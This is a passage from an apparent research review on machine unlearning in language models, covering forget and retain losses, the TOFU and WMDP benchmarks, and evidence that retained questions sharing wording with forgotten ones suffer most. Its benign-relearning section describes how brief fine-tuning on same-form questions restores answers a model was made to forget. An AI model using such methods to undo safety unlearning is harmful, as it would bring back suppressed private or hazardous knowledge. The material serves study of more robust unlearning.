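# Unlearning when the data to forget and the data to keep look alike: why retained behaviour is damaged and how target-specific directions limit the damage

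## What is unlearning, and what does it mean for two sets of prompts to share structure?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and in learning to do so it memorises some of its training data, which may include a person's private details or long passages of a copyrighted novel. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives these as reasons for deletion, along with knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. It also cites laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that their data be removed. Unlearning is difficult because the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that produce an unwanted answer also produce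 wanted ones, so changing them to remove the unwanted answer tends to spoil some of the others.

The forget set contains the examples whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set contains the examples on which the model should behave as before. Collateral damage is any loss of performance on data worth keeping. Researchers judge the unlearned model against a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set. The forget set has no influence on this reference, which also has no collateral damage because nobody has altered it after training.

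Hardly anyone can afford to build that reference for a large language model, because it means repeating the original training run for every deletion request. Outside auditors cannot build it at all, because companies don't share their training data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore drop the comparison and require only that the model stop memorising the forget set while preserving all other content. This goal is easier to check but looser. A model that responds with gibberish when asked about a forgotten author meets the forgetting half of the goal, whereas a model never trained on her would typically answer in fluent sentences with wrong facts.

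Benchmarks avoid the computation needed for full retraining by working on a small scale. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors and fine-tuned an existing model (trained it a little further) on their biographies. Because no earlier text mentions these people, another copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept, can stand in for a fully retrained one, as *DP2Unlearning* (2025) argues for its own experiments. Most comparisons with a "retrained" model in this literature use a fine-tuned copy of this kind.

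### Loss, gradient and the standard objective

A model's loss on an example is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. Maini and colleagues compute it by averaging the negative logarithm of each answer token's probability. The loss is about 0.1 when every token has probability 0.9 and rises to about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that weight grows slightly. Read as a vector, the gradient is a direction, a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights, and it is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a short step the other way:

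$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The forget and retain gradients are the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set, respectively.

Most unlearning methods repeat this step on a combined objective. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

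where $\theta$ again stands for the weights, $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has stopped giving the answer. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still behaves well on data to be kept, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Methods differ mainly in what they put in for the two losses.

### Forget losses

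Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest method. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so each step makes the correct answer less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and updates stay at full size even after the answer has vanished from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs on TOFU, performance on everything else soon fell to zero and the model produced gibberish. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with continued training on the retain set.

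Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half. The forget loss for one example becomes

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $r$ is the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ that the current model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the model gave to it before unlearning began. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer at a ten-billionth of its former probability gets a weight of about 0.18. (That ratio is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of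 an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) For a simple logistic model Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO.

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. Fan and colleagues noticed that NPO's weight is close to 1 for every example at the beginning, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent in the first epoch (one pass through the data), which is when they saw its performance elsewhere drop. They also found that NPO forgot short answers less well than long ones. SimNPO replaces the ratio of probabilities with the answer's own log-probability divided by its length $|y|$:

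$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. Short answers then get more of the early updates.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations, the vectors that one layer of the model passes to the next, rather than on output probabilities. On text from the forget set, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards another vector, so that they are no longer useful to later layers. On harmless text, a second loss term penalises the squared distance between the new activations and the old. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. The preprint calls the method CUT and computes the push by taking the activations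 for a prompt that addresses the model as a novice in, say, penetration testing and subtracting those for a prompt that addresses it as an expert. Later papers use RMU, which pushes towards a random vector instead, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes. Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at one layer and update that layer and the two before it.

### Retain terms and low-rank adapters

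Two retain losses are common with the output-based methods. The first continues training the model on the correct answers in the retain set, with the same loss as before. The second is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The penalty compares the current model's next-token predictions with the original model's. Further training pushes the model towards the correct answer even where the original model was unsure of it, whereas the KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. Forget and retain losses can be combined freely. For instance, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) pairs NPO, SimNPO and direct preference optimization each with a KL term and with a squared-error term.

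The retain term also helps with forgetting. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight in NPO on the largest TOFU split. As the weight rose from 0 to 2, the unlearned model came closer to the retrained reference on the forget set as well, but the effect reversed at higher weights. They conjecture that the retain term preserves answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes the facts. If so, a good unlearning method should preserve the wording that forget and retain examples share, because the retrained reference uses it too.

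In practice, the retain term covers fewer examples than its formula suggests. Maini and colleagues wanted the compute needed for unlearning to grow only with the size of the forget set, so they draw one retain example for each forget example. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) calculate in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* that, on the largest TOFU split, five passes through 400 forget examples use at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain examples. On the smallest split, the same calculation gives 200 of 3,960. The retain term never includes the remaining examples, so the model keeps its behaviour on them only if updates computed from other data happen to leave it intact.

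Many studies update only a small add-on to the model, known as a low-rank adapter or LoRA. A layer multiplies its input by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes that matrix and learns a correction,

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

in which $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The width they share, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, which is about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. Bushipaka and colleagues use rank 8 for unlearning in a model with 8 billion parameters. The saving matters doubly for methods that need statistics about many gradients, such as Fisher information, since a full table of how weights interact grows with the square of their number. But the adapter also limits the directions in which unlearning can move at all.

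### TOFU, WMDP and what their scores measure

TOFU stands for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, for a total of 4,000. In the three standard splits, the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors and keep the rest. Newer work such as *ICCU* (2026) still uses these splits. Two further test sets cover real authors and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues intended the retain set, the real authors and the world facts to be increasingly distant from the forgotten material.

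ROUGE-L recall finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct one, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. A model that has completely forgotten the data can still score above zero. Llama-2-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model in many of these experiments, scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before any training on them and 0.98 afterwards. It probably scored 0.36 before training because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question, so a wrong answer in the right form still shares words with the correct one.

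Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. Maini and colleagues compute three for each of the retain set, the real authors and the world facts. These are ROUGE-L recall, the probability of the correct answer, and a score based on the truth ratio. The truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true one, all adjusted for length. Because the mean is harmonic, a single value near zero makes model utility close to zero.

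Moderate damage to one set can still disappear in that mean. Fan and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-chat on the split that forgets 10 authors show it:

| Model | ROUGE-L recall, retain set | ROUGE-L recall, real authors | ROUGE-L recall, world facts | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Retrained reference | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
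| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Under NPO, recall on retained authors falls by half, while recall on real authors and world facts barely changes. Model utility drops by only 0.05 because six of its nine components come from these two more distant sets, and several of those six rose slightly. The retain column is therefore needed to measure collateral damage close to the forget set.

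TOFU measures forgetting by forget quality, the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from one distribution. Maini and colleagues use it to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of the retrained reference. Zhang and colleagues count any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, NPO reached 0.79 and SimNPO 0.99. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models, which is easier to achieve with the 40 questions of the smallest split than with the 400 of the largest.

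Extraction strength measures memorisation more directly. The tester gives the model the question and the first few tokens of the true answer, and finds the shortest opening from which the model completes the rest word for word. The score is the share of the answer that the tester did not have to supply, so it is close to 1 if the model can produce the whole answer from the question alone and close to 0 if it needs nearly all of the answer first. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report it for both sets in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, aiming for a low score on the forget set and a high score on the retain set.

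WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, concerns a whole domain instead of named people. Li and colleagues' preprint describes 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry (later papers count 3,668). Experts wrote them to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. During unlearning, the model trains not on these questions but on a forget set of biology papers and GitHub documents and a retain set of Wikipedia text. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25 per cent, the rate of random guessing, and does not change on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions in the same four-choice format. With CUT, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and only from 58.5 to 57.0 on MMLU. Here too, the average drop was spread unevenly across subjects. Li and colleagues report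 that accuracy fell sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions but held up on college biology and college computer science.

### Three ways for prompts to be alike

Many of TOFU's questions are nearly identical because GPT-4 wrote them from the same form for all 200 authors. The form had fields for birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre, awards, the parents' professions and book titles, and came with an instruction to put the author's full name in the question. In *CBD*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) picked out similar pairs with one question in the forget set and the other in the retain set. The forget set asks "Has any of Adib Jarrah's works been adapted into films or series?" and the retain set asks "Have any of Femi Oluwatoyin's works been adapted into films or series?" Apart from the verb, only the name differs. In another pair, both questions ask for the full name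 of an LGBTQ+ author born in Tehran, but the author to forget was born on 26 November 1972 and the one to keep on 22 September 1976.

The shared template is the wording or question form that such prompts have in common. The target-specific content is what only the forget prompt contains, here Jarrah's name and the facts about Jarrah. An ideal update would remove the target-specific content and leave the shared template alone.

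Wording is not the only way in which a retained prompt can be close to a forgotten one. Bushipaka and colleagues distinguish three kinds of neighbour, and illustrate them with Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence:

- Same subject: a fact ties the retained material to the target. A model that forgets Varchi's birthplace should still be able to answer questions about Florence.
- Same field: there is no direct tie, only a common profession, period or theme. Leonardo Bruni was also an Italian historian.
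- Same wording: the questions have the same form, whatever they are about. "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" matches "When was Donald Trump born?"

Bushipaka and colleagues credit the third category to earlier work, which found that it suffers most. All three categories describe the text, so anyone can judge them without examining the model's internals. Entanglement, by contrast, is the degree to which forget and retain data use the same structure inside the model, and two prompts that look alike need not be equally entangled.

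The common benchmarks mix the three kinds in different proportions, which makes their results hard to compare. In TOFU, every retained author shares a profession and a question form with the forgotten ones, and Bushipaka and colleagues point out that it has no neighbours of the Florence type. In WMDP, the forget set is running text and the test consists of exam questions, so when virology scores drop, the cause is more likely a shared subject than shared wording. Bushipaka and colleagues built their own retain data from real Wikipedia biographies, including both Florence-type neighbours and people of the same profession. They had a language model phrase the new questions in a similar form, and measured an average similarity of 40 per cent between forget and retain pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another. But they could not make a set that shares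 only wording, so in their data too, a drop on the same-profession questions could come from the profession or the phrasing.

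## Is retained data damaged more when it shares the subject or the wording?

Performance on retained questions seems to fall more when they share wording with the forgotten questions than when they share a subject, but the difference is modest. The most direct evidence comes from Chang and Lee's *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025). They made a model forget ten famous people and then tested it on three groups of questions it should still have been able to answer. Under all four unlearning methods, scores fell most on the group in the same form as the forgotten questions. However, scores on every group fell by at least 42 per cent, and the drop for the same-form group was only 3.5 to 9.1 percentage points larger than for the next worst group.

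### Three groups of neighbours

Earlier studies often chose their retained questions by subject. *Opt-Out* (2024), for example, gave each person to be forgotten ten neighbours. All ten were people with much-viewed Wikipedia pages, and each page linked to the target's page and received a link back. The reasoning was that training on general text might not teach the model to separate facts about the target from related facts. Chang and Lee compared this kind of neighbour with two others. They illustrate the three groups with J. K. Rowling as a target:

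- Linked people (182 questions): Emma Watson starred in the films of Rowling's books. The model should still know her first lead role.
- Same profession (150 questions): Mark Twain was also a writer. The model should still know on which river he worked as a steamboat pilot.
- Same form (212 questions): "When was Nelson Mandela born?" repeats a form from the forget set, but Mandela belongs to neither of the other groups.

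To build the third group, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder. "What year did Michael Crichton graduate from Harvard Medical School?" became "What year did {X} graduate from {X}?" They then measured how similar the masked questions were to each other, using the normalised Levenshtein similarity:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

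Here $|s|$ is the length of string $s$ in characters, and $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. "When was Varchi born?" has 21 characters and "When was Trump born?" has 20. Turning "Varchi" into "Trump" takes five edits, so the similarity is $1 - 5/21$, or about 0.76. With the names masked, the two questions are identical and the similarity is 1. The formula does not measure meaning. It gives "When was Varchi born?" and "What did Varchi write?" a similarity of 0.55, partly because both contain the same name.

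Chang and Lee counted two masked questions as similar in form if their similarity was 0.75 or higher, and as different if it was 0.4 or lower. They built the same-form group by finding clusters of at least three similar questions in the forget set and filling the placeholders with new people. Questions in the other two groups all had to differ in form from the forget set. The comparison is therefore between questions that share the forget set's subject but not its form, and questions that share only its form. They dropped any question that the model could not answer before unlearning.

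Chang and Lee define a shared subject narrowly, though. Every linked neighbour is a person, and the link must run both ways. Bushipaka and colleagues object that such a rule excludes Florence as a neighbour of Benedetto Varchi, because his page links to the city's but the city's does not link back. Chang and Lee did not test facts as close to the target as a birthplace, which might be damaged more than facts about an actress in a film of someone's book.

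### How far each group fell

Chang and Lee tested four unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all without a retain term in this first experiment. Two were gradient ascent and NPO, and the other two teach the model to refuse. The first refusal method, which they call IDK, fine-tunes the model to answer the forget questions with phrases such as "I don't know". The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to prefer such refusals to the true answers. Chang and Lee tuned all four methods to raise the forget score from 0.30 to between 0.65 and 0.75, so that no method would appear less damaging only because it had forgotten less.

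They scored retained answers by the mean of four measures. Two are ROUGE-L recall and the probability of the correct answer. The third compares the meaning of the model's answers before and after unlearning, and the fourth is the share of answers that a separate model judges to follow from the correct one. The table gives the percentage of this mean score that each group lost, calculated from the scores in their appendix:

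| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.3 | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 42.8 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| IDK | 72.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

The same-form group scored highest before unlearning (0.77, against 0.71 and 0.73) and lowest afterwards in every row, so its larger loss does not come only from dividing by a different starting value. The order also held in all eight combinations of method, learning rate and training length that Chang and Lee list in a separate check. Scores for the two groups chosen by subject fell by similar amounts under three of the four methods, which suggests that the kind of link to the subject made little difference.

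Most of the damage was common to all three groups. Chang and Lee report no distant group, such as general science questions, so their figures cannot separate the common loss caused by closeness to the forget set from that caused by unlearning too aggressive to spare even unrelated data.

Chang and Lee repeated the experiment on TOFU with a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat. The model had to forget two authors (40 questions), and they tested it on 34 same-form questions and 34 others. TOFU's retained authors are all invented, like the forgotten ones, so this should be a cleaner test of wording alone. Chang and Lee write that the same-form questions again suffered more, but the scores in their appendix mostly show the opposite. As labelled, the scores imply a loss of 35 per cent for the same-form questions and 42 per cent for the others under gradient ascent, and of 42 and 55 per cent under DPO. The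 others also lose more under IDK, and both groups lose 61 per cent under NPO. Swapping the two column headings would make most of the numbers match the text, so a labelling error is plausible. Without a correction, the TOFU result adds little evidence that shared wording causes more damage.

### The wording or the kind of fact?

Questions with the same form are usually about the same kind of fact. For example, "When was X born?" is always about a date of birth. A larger loss in the same-form group could therefore mean that unlearning damaged the model's response to that wording, or that it damaged the model's recall of birth dates however the question is worded.

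Chang and Lee tested this by rewording each retained question in three ways after unlearning. The new wording did not bring the answers back, as it should have if unlearning had damaged only the responses to the exact phrasing. Under gradient ascent, the same-form group lost 56 per cent on the paraphrases and the different-form group lost 49 per cent. The same-form group also lost more under the other three methods. Chang and Lee conclude that shared syntax is not the only cause and that the model is also sensitive to relationships in meaning. The difference between the groups is fragile, however, because their scores on the paraphrases after gradient ascent were practically equal, at 0.310 and 0.313. The same-form group lost more only because it had started at 0.70 instead of 0.62.

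In another test, the researchers kept the question forms but replaced the people with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Under gradient ascent, questions about people lost 51 per cent, while the four other kinds lost between 79 and 84 per cent. The pattern was the same with IDK. This counts against the idea that damage simply falls off with distance in subject, since the forget set is about people and questions about people should then have lost the most. But the model scored lower on the four other kinds before unlearning (0.58 to 0.66, against 0.77 for people), and uncertain answers may be easier to disturb.

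The underlying table also appears to contain errors. The entries for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to three decimal places in all four non-human categories. The DPO score for people is 0.721, the same as the forget score in that row, but the main experiment gives 0.135. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

Finally, Chang and Lee ran gradient ascent on questions of the same form and tracked the size of the gradient over about seven steps. It grew faster on other questions of that form than on questions of a different form, which shows that the loss on same-form questions became more sensitive to changes in the weights. But the harm that an update on one set does to the other depends on whether the two sets push the weights in the same direction, which the size of the gradient does not show.

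### Same-form data brings forgotten answers back

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does compare directions, but to explain a different failure. In benign relearning, an unlearned model recovers forgotten answers after further training on harmless data that does not contain the forgotten examples. Recovery shows that the weights still held some of the information, because a model that had lost it could not recover it from such data.

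Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with TOFU and Llama-2-7b-chat. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test was whether it would again give an author's full name from details such as the place and date of birth. For the author born in Kuwait City in 1956, the correct answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They prepared two sets for the further training:

- Same authors, other questions: "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The average similarity to the target questions is 0.23.
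- Same form, other authors: a question for the full name of an author born in Taipei, whose name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The average similarity is 0.45.

Yoon and colleagues computed these similarities with the same formula, but without masking, and averaged them over all pairs. A value of 0.45 is therefore not comparable with Chang and Lee's threshold of 0.75, and only the difference between the two sets matters.

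They unlearned the names with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. SCRUB trains the model to depart from its original predictions on the forget set and stay near them on the retain set. Then they trained the model on either the same-author set or the same-form set for up to 47 steps and counted how often a target's full name appeared. The same-form set brought back more names under all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few training steps on the same-form set restored names, while many steps on the same-author set restored none, even though the same-author questions contain the names the model was supposed to produce. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest but was the easiest to reverse.

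To check that neither set gave the answers away, Yoon and colleagues trained the retrained reference on both, and it produced no target name at any point they measured. The advantage of same-form data persisted when they unlearned by changing all weights instead of a low-rank adapter, and same-form training also brought names back in Phi-1.5B, a much smaller model. Recovery was faster when the further training used an adapter than when it changed every weight. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could screen for training data about a person it has agreed to forget, but it could hardly refuse every list of questions about other people's names.

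Data of the same form generally brings forgotten answers back more readily than data on the same subject. This finding concerns recovery, so it is only indirect evidence about the loss of utility, meaning performance on retained data. The experiment tests what repairs a model that has already unlearned, whereas collateral damage happens during unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues found that, inside the unlearned model, the same-form training set was substantially closer to the target questions than the same-author set was. They compared each set with the target questions by computing the cosine similarity between their average hidden states (the model's internal vectors) at the last token of each prompt, and between their average gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The result held for both measures and all three unlearning methods.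 Steps that lower the loss on same-form questions therefore tend to lower it on the target questions too. If the gradients are also aligned before unlearning, a step that raises the loss on the target questions should raise it on retained questions of the same form. That alignment is an assumption, because Yoon and colleagues took their measurements after unlearning.

They also separated each forgotten answer into template tokens and keyword tokens. The answer about the author from Kuwait City opens with "The full name of the fictitious author" and repeats the place and date of birth before it gives the name. The name is the keyword and almost everything else is template. Their loss ratio is

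$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

with each loss averaged over the tokens of its kind. A value above 1 means that the model finds the stock phrase more improbable than the secret. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the unlearning methods suppressed the common phrasing more than the names. Yoon and colleagues put this down to the rigid forms of both question and answer, which reinforce each other across examples. Further training on same-form questions then restores the phrase, and the name follows. This also bears on utility, because retained answers need the same phrase. An update that mostly suppresses the shared template will hurt them, while leaving much of the target-specific content in place.

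### The case for topic

Results on BLUR, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues released in 2025, support the opposite view that topic matters most for recovery. As Yoon and colleagues describe it, BLUR sorts the data for further training into three tiers by closeness to the forgotten topic. For a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books, the top tier describes the main characters, the middle tier covers wizards and magic in general, and the bottom tier is Lorem ipsum filler text. Hu and colleagues also built tiers for WMDP and for RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. They found that the closer the topic was, the more strongly the forgotten answers came back.

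Yoon and colleagues repeated these experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a KL penalty, and identified two problems in the original comparison. The tiers differ in size, and BLUR measures recovery after one pass through the data, so a larger tier gets more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can compare one tier's peak with another's low point. On WMDP, for instance, the middle tier overtook the top tier after two steps.

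They therefore gave every tier in a benchmark the same number of steps (9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU). After each step, they measured how closely the model's answers matched its answers before unlearning, and they kept the highest value. The closest topic lost most of its advantage. The middle tier often did nearly as well as the top tier, and for Harry Potter even Lorem ipsum restored about as much as text about Harry.

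Their own explanation of these results is weaker. They computed the similarity in wording between each tier and the target questions, and argue that it accounts for BLUR's pattern:

| Benchmark | Close topic | Middle | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.177 |
| Harry Potter | 0.189 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| RWKU | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.188 |

All nine values lie within 0.05 of each other. Lorem ipsum shares no question forms with Harry Potter trivia, so a similarity of 0.18 is probably near the level that any two texts reach by chance. In WMDP and RWKU, the order by wording is the same as the order by topic, so these benchmarks cannot separate the two explanations. Keeping only the highest value also hides differences in how quickly the answers return. The reanalysis removes much of the evidence for topic but does not establish that wording explains the results. The TOFU experiment,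 in which Yoon and colleagues varied form and subject separately, is better evidence for wording.

BLUR concerns recovery, but damage during unlearning can also depend on topic. Unlearning on WMDP caused uneven losses across exam subjects, which suggests this. That forget set was running text about a whole field, so it had no fixed question form for an update to damage. Wording probably matters most when the forget set consists of many short questions built on a few forms, as in TOFU and in Chang and Lee's study.

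### Choosing the retain set to match

If same-form questions suffer most, they are natural candidates for the retain set during unlearning. Chang and Lee tested this by adding a retain term to each of their four methods, drawing the data for it from one of their three groups, and measuring the loss on all three. The table shows the average percentage lost over the four methods, again calculated from the individual scores. (Their summary chart differs by up to 3.5 points in a few cells.)

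| Retain term | Tested on | No retain data | Retain data: linked people | Retain data: same profession | Retain data: same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Linked people | 58.3 | 50.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Further training | Same profession | 57.4 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| Further training | Same form | 65.8 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 46.8 |
| KL penalty | Linked people | 58.3 | 59.6 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
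| KL penalty | Same profession | 57.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 53.7 |
| KL penalty | Same form | 65.8 | 67.4 | 63.9 | 58.3 |

With further training on correct answers, same-form retain data cut the loss on same-form questions from 66 to 47 per cent, about 15 points better than the other two choices. It did about as well as data about linked people on the same-profession questions, and slightly worse on questions about the linked people themselves. With the KL penalty, same-form data was best in all three tests. Retain data chosen by subject left five of six losses larger than they were with no retain term. A retain term tends to slow forgetting, and Chang and Lee adjusted every run to the same level of forgetting, so these runs may have needed stronger forget updates that cancelled out the protection.

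The averages hide large differences between methods. With gradient ascent and further training, the same-form questions ended at 0.54 when the retain data had the same form, compared with 0.24 and 0.29 for the other two retain sets. With NPO, they ended at 0.37 with either the same-form or the linked-people retain set and 0.41 with the same-profession set, so matching the form brought no benefit. Even the best average in the table is little more than half the model's original score.

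*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a smaller gain from using a retain set built from neighbours of the target instead of general Wikipedia data. The neighbour score rose from 0.564 to 0.584 when gradient ascent was combined with further training, and from 0.603 to 0.616 when it was combined with a KL penalty. The forget score changed by less than 0.01 in both cases. This supports choosing retain data near the target but does not separate the effect of wording from that of subject.

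Bushipaka and colleagues found that the retain set also affects how well the model forgets. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions. Under both gradient difference and NPO, the model forgot less when the retain set covered people of the same profession than when it covered facts tied directly to the target, such as facts about Florence. They recommend mixing both kinds. They also propose pairing each forget question only with retain questions about the same target's neighbours, instead of cycling through the retain set regardless of target, and report that this made unlearning more stable. Whoever chooses the retain set still has to anticipate which legitimate questions people will ask later, because it can protect only the question forms it includes.

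### Changing what the forget loss attacks

Another remedy varies the wording of the forget set and leaves the retain set unchanged. In syntactic diversification, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each forget question in several ways, changing the phrasing or word order but not the meaning, and unlearned on the rewritten questions. The average similarity between the forget questions and the same-form questions about other authors fell from 0.45 to 0.22. Because the forget questions no longer all share a phrase, suppressing one phrase no longer raises the loss on all of them, and the update has to act on the names.

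The loss ratio accordingly approached 1 instead of climbing, which means the model suppressed names and phrasing to a similar degree. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, same-form training no longer brought the names back.

The effect on utility was large for the retained TOFU authors and small for distant knowledge. The mean score here is the average of ROUGE-L recall, the probability of the correct answer and the truth-ratio score:

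| Tested on | ROUGE-L recall, original questions | ROUGE-L recall, varied questions | Mean score, original questions | Mean score, varied questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Real authors | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The gain shrinks with distance from the forget set, as expected if rewording spares the shared template. But the retained authors are closest to the forget set in both subject and form, so this pattern does not prove that the template is responsible. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better utility to the model needing fewer steps to forget the varied questions, since fewer steps do less damage. Even the better result is poor, because a model fine-tuned on TOFU recalls retained answers almost perfectly before unlearning, and 0.41 is far below that.

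Rewording changes the questions, but the forget loss still covers every token of the answer. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, propose to leave most of those tokens out. Ordinary unlearning methods also push down the probability of pronouns, prepositions and general nouns, which carry no private information and which the model needs everywhere else. Their method, selective unlearning, first identifies the tokens in the forget set that matter for the unwanted information and then unlearns only those. One way to write such a loss for a single answer is

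$$\ell_{\text{selective}} = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the forget loss on token $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. In the example from Kuwait City, an ideal selection would contain the tokens of "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" and leave out "The full name of the fictitious author". Wan and colleagues combined their selection with six existing unlearning algorithms on two benchmarks. They report that it forgot the target data effectively and preserved significantly more of the model's utility on the retain set.

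The loss ratio suggests why this should help. Template tokens outnumber the name in many TOFU answers, so when the loss is averaged over all tokens, much of each update acts on phrasing that retained answers share. But even with those tokens removed from the loss, the probability of "Basil" still depends on how the model processes the whole question. The gradient for that one token therefore also reaches the weights that handle "What is the full name of the author born in", which the model uses to answer for every author it should keep.

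## Why does an update aimed at one answer change another?

An unlearning update changes other answers because they depend on the same weights. For a small step, the damage to a retained answer is proportional to the inner product of the forget gradient and the retain gradient, which is large when both are long and point in similar directions. Measurements on TOFU broadly fit this account. A controlled experiment on six small models also suggests that the damage arises partly because the models use the same internal structure for the data to forget and the data to keep.

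### The effect of one step

Let $g_f$ be the forget gradient and $g_r$ the retain gradient. One step of gradient ascent on the forget set moves the weights from $w$ to $w+\eta g_f$. Each weight changes the retain loss by roughly its own movement times its entry in $g_r$. Adding these changes gives

$$L_r(w+\eta g_f)-L_r(w)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_i g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}\;=\;\eta\,\langle g_f,g_r\rangle$$

The sum is the inner product of the two gradients. In a model with two weights, a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a retain gradient of (1, −2) have an inner product of $3\cdot 1+1\cdot(-2)=1$, so a step with $\eta=0.01$ raises the retain loss by about 0.01. The same step raises the forget loss by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the forget gradient, or $0.01\cdot(9+1)=0.1$.

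The inner product is also the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

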